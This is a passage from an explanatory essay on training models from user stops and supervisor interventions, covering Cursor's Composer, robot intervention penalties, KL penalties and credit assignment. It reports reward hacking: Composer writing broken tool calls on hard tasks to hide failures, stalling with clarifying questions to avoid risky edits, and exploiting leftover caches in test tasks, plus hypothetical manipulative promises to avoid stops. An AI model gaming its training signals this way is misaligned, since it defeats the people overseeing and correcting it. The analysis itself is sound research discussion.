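The cause of the companion apps' manipulative goodbyes is unclear. Developers have been more open about two other kinds of system, a coding model that learns from its users' reactions and robots that lose a point whenever a person intervenes. Both improved in some tests but sometimes learned to avoid bad scores without doing the task.

### A coding model retrained on its users

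Composer is the coding agent in Cursor, the editor whose five-hourly releases were described earlier. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. The product is now called Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

In each training cycle, software in the editor turns users' actions into signals. The company collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, converts the signals into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. Jackson and colleagues say the rewards are noisy even when the data come from the current version, so each update needs a large batch. Older data would also make it easier to train a behaviour past the point where it helps.

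Cursor also trains its models in simulated coding sessions, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says the model can sometimes work out that it is running in a fake environment.

The company A/B tested the results on Composer 1.5. With live training, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses were 10.3% faster. The post gives no sample sizes, and the faster responses may explain some of the drop in complaints. Still, an edit that stays in the code is better evidence of quality than a response that nobody stopped, because the user has had time to find out whether the code works.

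The live training also went wrong in two ways. The first involved tool calls, the structured instructions a model writes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen even though a broken call never earns a reward. Suppose a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and the baseline is 0.8, the average across all tasks. On a hard task where valid calls succeed 30% of the time, they average −0.4, which becomes −1.2 after the baseline is subtracted. Broken calls are discarded, so they contribute 0 to the update. Training therefore makes valid calls less likely on that task and shifts the lost probability to broken calls. On an easy task where valid calls succeed 95%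 of the time, they average 0.9, or +0.1 after subtraction, so they become more likely, and the model ends up breaking calls only on tasks where it tends to fail.

Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a developer deleted stopped responses and scored the rest for quality, a model could likewise learn to provoke stops on questions it usually gets wrong.

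The second failure was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer learned to put off risky ones by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor changed the reward function to stabilize the editing rate but does not say how.

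An earlier Cursor model shows that a reward for holding back can work well if there is a point at which it stops paying. Tab, which suggests code as the user types, can also show nothing. In the simplified reward that Jackson and colleagues give for it, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns

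$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

on average, so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total while seeing a fifth fewer.

The stop penalty has no such point, because a one-line question always earns +1 and even the best full answer can earn no more than that. A model trained only on stops would therefore have the same reason as Composer to keep asking questions, and no reason to go back to answering.

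### Whether real users expose the tricks

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to the reward is a possible weak point. But they argue that cheating is also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users object because they are trying to get something done, and their complaints about each attempt serve as bug reports.

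This argument works best for failures that annoy the person who sees them. A user whose agent keeps writing broken tool calls will probably notice that the work isn't getting done. But any single clarifying question could look reasonable, and only someone comparing thousands of sessions could see that the agent was making far fewer edits. Cursor found the problem by monitoring the editing rate, which no individual user sees.

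Cursor's later experience supports both sides. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tricks the model found in artificial tasks where it had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one task, it worked out the format of a leftover Python type-checking cache to recover a deleted function's signature, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. No user was there to object, which fits the argument about simulations. But Cursor caught these tricks with automated monitoring agents, and a user who saw only working code might not have objected.

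Jackson and colleagues also argue that a higher reward means a better model, provided the reward captures what users want. Persisting edits and an absence of complaints track what users want fairly closely. The absence of a stop tracks it much less closely, since most objections in the SWE-chat data came after the agent had finished.

### Penalizing a robot for each intervention

Robotics offers a closer match to the penalty itself. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained robots without any reward for the task. A supervisor watches the robot and can take over for a few steps. The action just before a takeover scores −1 and every other action scores 0. The robot learns, by reinforcement learning, to act in ways that make takeovers rare.

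The usual alternative is for the robot to imitate the supervisor's corrections, which limits it to roughly the supervisor's skill. Luo and colleagues observe that a mistake is often easier to notice than to correct well. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, while a car that avoided interventions would learn to stay out of that situation.

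In simulation, they separated the supervisor's skill at the task from its judgement of the robot. One kind of supervisor estimated how much better its own action would be than the robot's and usually intervened when the gap was large enough. Another intervened at random. The results with the least skilled supervisors show how much the timing mattered (a score of 100 is the level of a good reference controller):

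| Task | Supervisor's own score | Penalty, informed interventions | Penalty, random interventions | Imitating corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen in a robotic hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The robots trained with informed interventions far outperformed their supervisors. They usually learned much less from random interventions, although the hopping robot still reached 75, so timing wasn't the only thing it learned from. In a separate test, the trained robot performed worse when the supervisor's judgement was made less accurate.

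The method also worked with a real person. An operator supervised a robot arm as it learned, from camera images, to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. After six rounds of training, or about 20 minutes, the arm succeeded every time. On a second task, unfolding a cloth, it succeeded 95% of the time after seven rounds.

These results show that a penalty for interventions can teach a task well. They depend on an assumption that Luo and colleagues state openly: the supervisor is more likely to intervene when the robot acts badly. Their guarantee makes the role of this assumption visible:

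$$V^{\star} - V^{\text{learned}} \;\le\; \min\{V^{\star} - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^{\star} - V^{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Each V is the total true reward that a policy can expect. V* belongs to the best possible policy, V^exp to the supervisor's own policy, and V^ref to the reference policy, which the supervisor has in mind when judging the robot. The learned policy falls short of the best possible policy by at most as much as the better of the supervisor's and reference policies does, plus a remainder. In that remainder, δ is how much worse than the supervisor's choice an action must be before the supervisor steps in, and ε measures how often the learned policy departs from the supervisor's and reference policies. The discount factor γ is usually close to 1, so dividing by 1 − γ makes the remainder large. When γ is 0.99, the division multiplies δε by 100.

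If a supervisor tolerates a lot, δ is large and the guarantee is weak. Many Claude Code users objected only after the agent had finished, and they may have been this tolerant. The proof also assumes that acting like the supervisor is among the best ways to avoid interventions. That assumption fails whenever readers stop a good answer because they already have what they need.

### Why avoiding interventions is not enough

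*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) explains what happens when interventions carry less information. Suppose a supervisor intervenes only when a delivery robot is about to hit someone. A robot that delivers parcels carefully never triggers an intervention, but neither does one that drives in circles in an empty car park, one that stays in its garage, or one that switches among these behaviours from day to day. Training that counts only interventions won't favour the robot that delivers parcels over the others.

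The mathematics describes a policy by d(s, a), the share of its (discounted) time that it spends taking action a in situation s. If φ(s, a) is the chance that this action triggers an intervention, the policy's intervention rate is

$$\mathcal{I}(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

The possible values of d form a polytope, a many-sided solid. Because the intervention rate is a weighted sum, the policies with the lowest rate all lie on one face of the polytope, which can be as small as a single corner. If the supervisor intervenes whenever the robot departs from the best action, only the best policy remains. If the supervisor objects only to one bad action in one situation, the face is large and contains many useless policies. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies on that face.

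One experiment used a simulated lunar lander. The supervisor stopped the run when the craft was descending too fast near the ground, and the craft lost a point for each stop. A lander trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground, so it avoided the penalty but never landed. A simulated running robot learned a less extreme solution, bouncing up and down while moving slowly forward.

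A system trained with the stop penalty would have a similar choice. A reader who stops responses only at visible errors would never stop a correct answer or a vague one that makes no definite claims, so the penalty would give both the same score.

### Staying near a prior policy

The repair that Pronovost and colleagues propose is to keep the trained policy close to a prior policy, one that already knows something about the task. In their experiments, the prior usually came from imitating demonstrations and was still far from perfect. The new objective is to maximize

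$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\right]$$

The first term is the expected penalty for interventions. The second is a KL penalty, with strength ω, on moving away from the prior π₀. When ω is very small, the KL penalty breaks ties among the policies that avoid all interventions, so training picks the one most like the prior. Without a prior, the method in *RLIF* breaks ties in favour of the most random behaviour.

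The repaired lander landed because its prior encoded roughly how to reach the ground and the interventions trained it not to descend too fast. When the researchers made the supervisor so strict that it objected even to normal descents, the lander learned to approach more slowly than in any demonstration, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. When the supervisor monitored only sideways movement, some landers still crashed, because nothing in the interventions discouraged crashing.

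A second set of tests made the interventions less reliable. In some runs the stop came a fixed number of steps late. In others, the supervisor stopped the run for no reason or failed to react when it should have. These were the success rates:

| Interventions | Only avoiding interventions | Also staying near the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 8 steps late | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 20 steps late | 0.35 | 0.99 |
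| 32 steps late | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 64 steps late | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| A 90% chance of a baseless stop in each run | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| A 99% chance of a baseless stop in each run | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 90% of justified stops missing | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| 99% of justified stops missing | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The middle column varies a lot between runs, with margins of up to about 0.27, so only its large differences, such as the collapse at 32 steps, are meaningful. A late stop assigns the −1 to an action that may have been unrelated to the problem, and without a prior the policy has no other information about the task.

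All three disturbances have counterparts in chat. Readers react late, some stop a response because their phone rings, and many let a bad answer finish. The repaired method worked despite all three until almost every run was stopped for no good reason. Few runs then lasted long enough to show how the policy's attempts would have turned out.

The supervisors in these experiments were programs, mostly based on a policy that already performed the task very well. Pronovost and colleagues chose this setup to control how informative the interventions were, and they list the lack of human supervisors as a limitation. The comparison doesn't contradict the results in *RLIF*, where the interventions were informative and a supervisor could show the robot what to do. The way the training software records the end of a run also matters, because in one test the policy learned to avoid stops that carried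 no penalty.

### What the KL penalty can do for text

Language models already have a version of this repair in the KL penalty. The reference model serves as the prior policy because it can already write useful answers before training on stops begins. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when the strength of the penalty, β, is zero, the objective does not depend on the original model. Nothing in the objective then keeps a model that starts out writing well from getting worse, except where good writing prevents stops.

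A lander can reach the ground without any intervention, so landing and hovering score the same, and even a tiny KL penalty can decide between them. But in chat, a useful answer usually has some chance of being stopped. If a manipulative answer has a lower chance, it scores higher, and the KL penalty has to outweigh that gain.

How strong it must be follows from a standard result. The policy that maximizes the expected score R minus β times the KL divergence is

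$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where x is the prompt and y a response. Take the earlier ten-chunk answer, which scored 0.26 as it stood and 0.55 with an opening promise that halved the stop probability. Suppose the model chooses only between these two versions. The table gives the share of answers that would contain the promise once training had reached its optimum.

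| β | Promise in 1 of 100 reference answers | Promise in 1 of 10,000 reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0.2% |
| 0.04 | 94% | 13% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If the promise had no effect on stops, its share would stay where it started for any β above zero, as in the lander's case. Once the promise reduces stops, a weak penalty barely limits the growth of its share.

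Developers often choose KL penalty coefficients at which this promise would take over. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites 0.04 as a common value in training with rewards that a program can verify, and treats 1 as a strong stress test. These values are only loosely comparable because recipes scale their rewards differently and some average the penalty over tokens. In one experiment in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), coefficients of 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as no KL penalty, and the researchers had to use 10 to show a difference.

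The reference model also has to contain information that the stops don't provide. Pronovost and colleagues trained a policy on interventions alone and used it as a prior. The prior succeeded nearly half the time, and training on the same interventions while staying close to it brought no meaningful improvement. For text, this is a reason to use a reference model from before any training on stops.

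A fast release cycle could undermine this without anyone intending it. If a developer replaced the reference model with the newest version after every cycle, they would be measuring each cycle's drift from a model that had already drifted. In the formula, ten full cycles at a β of 1 have the same effect as one at 0.1, and 25 have the same effect as one at 0.04. At five hours each, 25 cycles take just over five days. Real updates are far too small to reach the optimum in one cycle, so the drift would be slower but in the same direction.

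### How many recipes still include it

Recent papers are split on this kind of KL penalty. *ARMOR* (2026) calls it the standard defence against overoptimization in reinforcement learning for language models. But the main baseline in that paper is DAPO, a widely used method from 2025. *Sparse but Critical* notes that DAPO removes the penalty from the earlier method GRPO.

Of ten recipes from 2025 and 2026, three include the penalty in their standard form, six leave it out, and one applies it to only part of the data. The ten are not a random sample, so these proportions are only a rough guide.

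*ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, sets the coefficient of its KL penalty at 0.1 to prevent over-optimization. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also includes a KL term. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a small model trained with GRPO averaged 53.4% on five sets of mathematics problems with the penalty and 54.0% without it.

The six that leave out the penalty include DAPO and the GLM-5 and Kimi recipes that Lambert describes. *Environment Duels* (2026) sets the penalty's coefficient to zero, and *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* adds the penalty only as a variation on its usual recipe. *RLP* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning during pretraining, found that the penalty brought no overall benefit and took extra memory and time.

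*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model on mathematics and then on chat. It uses a KL penalty to preserve the model's mathematical ability, but does not apply the KL penalty to the chat data, where a stop penalty would be used.

The small difference in *Self-Aligned Reward* is weak evidence about training on stops, because a stop, unlike the paper's mathematics problems, provides no way to check whether an answer is right.

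Composer 2 shows that keeping the penalty isn't always enough. Even with a KL term, the model started leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments and at times used only the terminal. Cursor watches for such habits during training and adds new rewards to counter them. That works for habits someone has thought to look for, so a developer training on stopped responses would have to know in advance which sentences to count.

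## Which words a stop should be charged to

A KL penalty limits how far a model drifts, but it doesn't separate the faulty part of a stopped response from the rest. The simple stop penalty penalizes every token equally, whereas a more precise rule would penalize only the words that led to the stop. Finding those words is a problem of credit assignment, which means using a response's score to decide which of its parts training should make more or less likely.

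### One answer and five rules

Suppose a user asks how to undo the last Git commit but keep the work in it. The model writes 80 tokens a second, and the user presses stop after ten seconds. The log then holds 800 tokens in five passages:

| Passage | Tokens | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1–30 | Restates the request |
| Command | 31–60 | Recommends `git reset --hard HEAD~1` |
| Background | 61–400 | Explains correctly what a commit is |
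| Shared work | 401–740 | Gives correct advice about commits that colleagues already have |
| Recovery | 741–800 | Begins a correct note on getting back a lost commit |

The user stopped because of the command, which would remove the commit's work from their files. (With `--soft` in place of `--hard`, Git would have kept it.) A developer could charge this stop in at least five ways:

| Rule | Tokens charged | Share of the charge on the command passage |
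|---|---|---|
| Same blame for every token | 1–800 | 4% |
| Blame on the last 60 tokens | 741–800 | 0% |
| Blame on 30 tokens, set back by the reading lag | 24–53 | 77% |
| A learned cost for each passage | Those that made readers stop in many other logs | Depends on the estimates |
| Blame located by the user's next message | Those that the message makes less likely | Depends on the message |

Equal blame is less harmful than you might expect from its 4%. If the command would have made the reader stop no matter what came next, the updates on the wording of the later passages cancel out over many responses, as they do for text after the last possible stop, while the penalties on the wrong command add up. The 740 tokens after the command passage still add noise by pushing the weights in random directions at every update, but a developer with enough data can average this out. A more precise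 rule needs less data only if it picks the right words.

### How far behind the reader is

The last tokens written before a stop may not be the ones the user objected to, because models write much faster than people read. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists 79 to 97 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5.5, depending on the setting, 83 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 58 to 79 for GPT-6 Astra. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Fable 5 at about 91. A speed of 80 tokens a second is therefore typical of leading models, though a product may show the text more slowly than the model writes it.

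For reading, the best estimate comes from a review of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. He also reports older estimates by a researcher named Carver, of 450 words a minute for skimming and 650 for scanning a text to find a word. Brysbaert doubts that skimming is a separate way of reading, but the figures are useful as upper limits. At three quarters of a word per token, readers would have reached these points when the model had written 800 tokens:

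| Way of reading | Words a minute | Token reached after ten seconds | Reading lag in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the normal range | 175 | 39 | 761 |
| Average | 238 | 53 | 747 |
| Fast end of the normal range | 300 | 67 | 733 |
| Skimming | 450 | 100 | 700 |
| Scanning | 650 | 144 | 656 |

The last-token rule puts the whole penalty on the recovery note, which the average reader would need well over two minutes to reach. Even someone scanning would have covered less than a fifth of the text by the time of the stop.

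If nobody has read the last tokens, charging them can't teach the model to write them better. It does teach the model to finish sooner. Take the last token before the stop, and suppose the reader will press the button at that moment unless the response has just ended. With the earlier weights of −1.8 for a stopped response and +0.2 for a completed one, the expected update is

$$-1.8\sum_{a \neq \text{end}} \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;+\; 0.2\,\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(\text{end} \mid s) \;=\; 2\,\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(\text{end} \mid s)$$

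Because all the probabilities add up to 1, the sum over the other tokens equals minus the gradient for the end token. The result only makes the model more likely to end the response, and the wrong command stays as likely as before. Ending early would also hide the mistake, because the average reader needs about 7.5 seconds to read the first 40 tokens, which include the command, and by then the model has written 600. An answer shorter than 600 tokens would finish and score +1 before this reader could object.

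The last tokens sometimes do cause the stop. Some readers jump to the newest line, and others stop the response because it keeps getting longer, in which case the cause is the decision to continue. A person watching a coding agent may also react to its latest action within a second or two. Readers are fewer tokens behind when the model generates more slowly. In the first Git example, which ran at 15 tokens a second for four seconds, the average reader would have been only about 40 tokens behind.

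### Setting the blame back

A smaller version of this problem arose in robotics and game research long before chatbots. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which a person watches an agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict these reactions and then takes the action it predicts will get the best one. But if the agent acts several times a second, a key press may refer to something it did a few actions ago.

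TAMER handles the delay by spreading each reaction over recent actions. The designer first chooses a curve, f, for how long people take to react. The share of a key press that goes to action i is the area under the curve for the time when that action was under way:

$$k_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

Here x is the number of seconds before the key press, and action i lasted from t_i to t_{i−1} seconds before it. The shares add up to 1, so each can serve as the probability that the person meant that action. Knox and Stone set the curve to zero for the last 0.2 seconds before the key press because nobody reacts that fast.

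One test used Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The agent chose a new action about every 0.15 seconds, and the curve was flat between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a trainer presses a key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The agent averages the features of these actions, weighted by these shares, predicts the trainer's reaction to that average, and corrects its model by the size of its error.

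Nineteen people trained the car. On average, their agents collected more reward over 20 attempts than agents using Sarsa, the standard method described earlier. But the agents with the worst trainers did somewhat worse than the better-tuned Sarsa agent. The experiment didn't include a version without the spreading, so it doesn't show how much the spreading contributed.

The same curve would fail on streamed text if a developer applied it to when the model wrote each token. At 80 tokens a second, 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the stop covers tokens 752 to 784, which are in the unread recovery note. TAMER assumes that people see each action as it happens. For text, the developer has to estimate where the reader was, then count the reaction time back from there.

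In the example, the average reader was at token 53. Judging a command takes longer than reacting to a moving car, so the rule in the table goes back 30 tokens, or nearly six seconds of reading, and most of the blame falls on the command passage. But readers differ, and someone who skimmed to token 100 could have objected to a sentence at token 80, which this window would miss. A developer who knew nothing about the reader could spread the blame evenly over tokens 1 to 144, which would cover even a reader who was scanning. The other 656 tokens would get no blame. The command passage would get only 21% of it, but that is still more than five times its share when every token is blamed equally.

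### Recording what people read

A developer could also measure the reader's position. Chang and colleagues came close to this with a website that recorded, about ten times a second, which character of the response the participant's mouse was pointing to and which one they were looking at, as estimated from their webcam. The furthest character reached gives an estimate of how much of the text the person had read. It was also informative about quality, since people were more likely to prefer a response they had read further into.

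Gaze is hard to collect outside a study, but mouse movements may provide much of the same information. Predictions of people's preferences were 64% accurate with both signals, 63% without gaze and 61% without the mouse. The mouse followed the eyes closely only in medium and long responses, where people had to move it to the text box to scroll. The two were only weakly related in short responses, but this matters less for stops in responses generated at 80 tokens a second, because the text soon fills the screen.

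Chang and colleagues then used the predictions to train eight small models, and GPT-4.1-mini rated the models' answers on a ten-point scale. Training raised the ratings by 0.12 points with a text-only reward model and by 0.35 with one that also used mouse data. Adding gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19, which the researchers suspect happened because the reward model had fitted noise in the webcam recordings.

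The study did not involve stops, but it shows why even a good tracker would leave some doubt. Some people read steadily to the end, some went back over what they had seen, and some barely read the response at all, so the furthest point a person reached is not always where they were when they made up their mind. Tracking people's eye or mouse movements without consent would also invade their privacy, as Chang and colleagues warn.

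Even a perfect record of what the user read cannot show whether they stopped the response because they objected to it or because they were satisfied. If the answer had given the right command and the user had copied it and pressed stop, a precise window would put the penalty on the command, the most useful part of the response. Spreading the penalty equally over all the words would penalize the command less.

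### Learning a cost for each passage

A developer with many logs can estimate which passages lead to stops without assuming a fixed window. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, worked out a method for agents that a person may halt, such as a self-driving car with an uneasy passenger. They assume that every action has a hidden cost for the observer and that the costs add up. The chance of a stop at step h depends on the running total:

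$$p_h = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C_h - b)}}, \qquad C_h = \sum_{t=1}^{h} c(s_t, a_t)$$

Here c is the cost of taking action a_t in situation s_t, and b sets how often people stop when nothing has gone wrong. The formula is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any total into a probability.

With b at 3.89 and a cost of 3.04 for a visible error, the formula gives the stop probabilities used earlier, 2% before the error and 30% at every later gap. A second error of the same kind would raise the stop probability to 90%, and a third to 99.5%. Costs can also be negative, so a good action can offset an earlier mistake.

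The agent never sees the costs, only whether the person stopped it. It looks for the costs that make the record most likely. For a run that someone stopped at step t*, the logarithm of that likelihood is

$$\log p_{t^*} + \sum_{h < t^*} \log(1 - p_h)$$

The first term covers the stop, and the sum covers every earlier step at which the person could have stopped the agent but didn't. A run that nobody stopped contributes only terms of the second kind. (The full method also subtracts a small penalty for large costs.)

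Steps without a stop make it possible to tell which words to blame for a stop. Suppose the background passage follows the right command in 1,000 other answers, and 20 readers stop after it. The 980 who continued are evidence that the passage's penalty should be close to zero. The passage therefore can't explain why 30% stop when it follows the wrong command, so the estimate assigns the penalty to the command. TAMER, by contrast, learns nothing from a trainer's silence, because the trainer may not be paying attention.

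Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in an estimated cost shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of times the agent has taken that action in that situation. Costs are harder to estimate when a stop is almost certain or very unlikely, because another mistake then barely changes the probability of a stop. Stops in chat may well be rare enough for this to matter. Few passages recur word for word, so the developer would need a network that generalizes across similar text.

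### What learned costs achieved in a driving game

The practical version trains three networks to estimate the costs and uses the lowest estimate, so that the agent doesn't avoid actions just because it has rarely tried them. It also gives the agent the running total of the costs as an extra input, and discounts future rewards by the estimated chance that the run will last long enough to collect them.

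The main tests used a driving game that the team built, in which a car earns reward for overtaking others on a five-lane road. In one test, an imaginary passenger disliked coins on the road and became more likely to end the drive each time the car collected one. In the other, five human supervisors watched recorded drives by agents ranging from random to expert and ended them when they felt "continual discomfort". A model trained on the resulting 512 terminations then simulated the passenger.

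| Training method | Reward, coin test | Reward, human terminations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Fixed penalty for each termination | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Learned costs | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Learned costs, also subtracted from the reward at every step | 6.0 | 11.8 |

Of these methods, the fixed penalty is most like a stop penalty. Learned costs clearly beat it in the coin test, where the simulated passenger followed the logistic formula exactly. When humans made the terminations, learned costs led by only 0.9, less than the typical variation between runs of either method. Subtracting the estimated running total from the reward gave the best result in one test but undid most of the gain in the other.

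The improvement came partly from identifying the words responsible for a stop and partly from the discount for the chance of not being stopped. When the team removed this discount but kept the learned penalties, the scores fell to 6.9 and 5.9, and the score on the human data was lower than with the fixed penalty.

Streamed text would add a difficulty because readers lag behind the model, whereas the passenger in the driving game sees every move immediately. In the Git answer, the average reader reaches the end of the command when the model is at token 600. Until then, the method would count each moment without a stop as evidence that the command is harmless, although the reader hasn't read it yet. To avoid this, the developer would have to add up costs only over the text the reader had probably read, which again requires an estimate of the reading lag.

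### Blame without a change of incentive

Learned costs measure what makes people stop, which is not always a fault. A complete answer at the top of a response would get a high cost if readers left after it. A soothing sentence that cut the stop probability from 30% to 15% would get a cost of −0.89. Because the costs add up, the model would get the same credit for that sentence in a correct answer, where it would lower the stop probability from 2% to 0.8%. With accurate estimates, the model would learn exactly which sentences keep readers from stopping, so the penalty would be more efficient but the incentive to avoid stops would remain.

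Tennenholtz and colleagues see no conflict between avoiding termination and earning reward, because a longer drive gives the car more time to overtake. That holds in their driving game, where overtaking earns its own reward and the final scores exclude the penalties. But under a plain stop penalty, the only reward is for reaching the end without being stopped.

TAMER weakens one part of the incentive because its agent seeks only the best immediate reaction. A model trained this way would have little reason to write a promise now to prevent a stop ten sentences later, though it would still favour text that pleases people right away.

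### Using the next message

What the user writes after a stop can show both where the problem was and whether there was one. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn that message into a separate score for each token. They run the model twice over the response it has already written, once with the original prompt and once with the user's next message added to it. The score of token i is the change in its log-probability:

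$$A_i = \log v_i - \log u_i$$

Here u_i is the token's probability with the original prompt, and v_i is its probability with the user's next message added. Both are conditional on the earlier part of the response. Training makes a token less likely if the model would have been less likely to write it after seeing the message.

Suppose the user stops the Git answer and writes, "That would delete my work." With this message in the prompt, the probability of "hard" after `git reset --` might fall from 60% to 5%, which gives a score of −2.5. Words whose probability doesn't change score 0. But the correct background passage after the command might also get negative scores, because a model with the complaint in its prompt would probably correct the command at that point instead.

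In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for a more formal version of an email, and words such as "Hey" and "Just" got strongly negative scores. When another user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", every word scored close to zero. So if a user stopped a response because the phone rang or because the answer was already sufficient, and then asked a new question, the stop would do little harm.

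Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 WildChat conversations, which earlier researchers had selected because they contained feedback. The model's scores rose on all five tests, by between 0.8 and 2.6 points. When they trained it on a random sample of conversations instead, three scores rose by up to 1.4 points and two fell slightly. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on a test of general chat but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. These results look better than those Liu and colleagues got from bare good-or-bad labels, though the models and tests differed. Older OpenAI models had written the logged responses, so the training was not on-policy.

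This method doesn't use the stop itself. A response gets no reward for reaching its end, so there is no direct reward for keeping people from stopping it. Other incentives remain, because an approving reply can raise the scores of the text it responds to, whether that text was helpful or merely flattering. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could encourage misleading answers this way, and that the method can't separate such feedback from honest feedback.

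The method also needs a user message after the response. The researchers had to leave out about 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 selected conversations because they consisted of a single prompt and response. Someone who stops a bad answer and closes the page would therefore have no influence on training.

### Correcting one passage with a hint

A developer can write the missing message. Cursor did this for Composer 2.5 because its coding agent's sessions can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a single score at the end gives little information about any one decision. In its example, the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found", and goes on to make hundreds of valid calls, so the mistake hardly affects the final reward.

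Cursor's method inserts a short hint just before the faulty step, such as a reminder of the available tools. With the hint, the model is less likely to choose the wrong tool and more likely to choose a valid one. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it, for that step only, while the reward for the whole session still applies. Cursor used this for coding style and communication as well as tool errors, but it has published no comparison that isolates the method's effect.

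*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) provides a comparison for a model that solves problems step by step. A second model criticized each step, and the solver learned to answer as it would have after reading the criticism. This beat training on a right-or-wrong reward by 16.11 points, though much of that gain could come from the extra information in the criticism, whatever its position. It also beat training with the full reference solution by 5.27 points, which suggests that matching feedback to individual steps helps in its own right. The criticism mainly changed the tokens where the reasoning failed and left the correct ones alone.

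For the Git answer, the hint could be "The user wants to keep the work in this commit", placed just before the command. Training would then favour `--soft` at that point without changing the other passages. Unlike a penalty, the hint also gives the model something to write instead. But a person or another model has to work out what went wrong before writing the hint. When a tool is missing, the error message shows what went wrong. When a user stops a response without explaining why, the stop shows only roughly where the problem is, and a wrong guess about the cause would train the model to change a passage that had nothing wrong with it.

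## What value to give the text that was never written

The developer has to choose a score for the whole response before dividing the blame for a stop among its words. A stopped response has no ending for a grader to read, so the developer has to assign a value to the missing text. That value determines whether the model gains or loses when a reader presses stop.

### One question and six scores

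Suppose three people ask how to undo the last Git commit but keep the work in it, and each stops the answer partway. The first answer correctly explains what a commit is but hasn't given a command yet. The second recommends the wrong command, `git reset --hard HEAD~1`. The third gives the right command, `git reset --soft HEAD~1`, and the user copies it and stops the explanation that follows.

The developer's grader gives a complete answer +1 if it works and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose that, if it had not been stopped, the model would have reached a working answer 80% of the time after the explanation, 10% of the time after the wrong command (by correcting itself) and every time after the right command. The average grades would then have been 0.6, −0.8 and 1, respectively.

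| Score for the stopped answer | Explanation only | Wrong command | Right command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Give it zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask it | no update | no update | no update |
| Grade the partial text | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Estimate the value of the likely ending | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Finish it offline ten times and average the grades | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1 |

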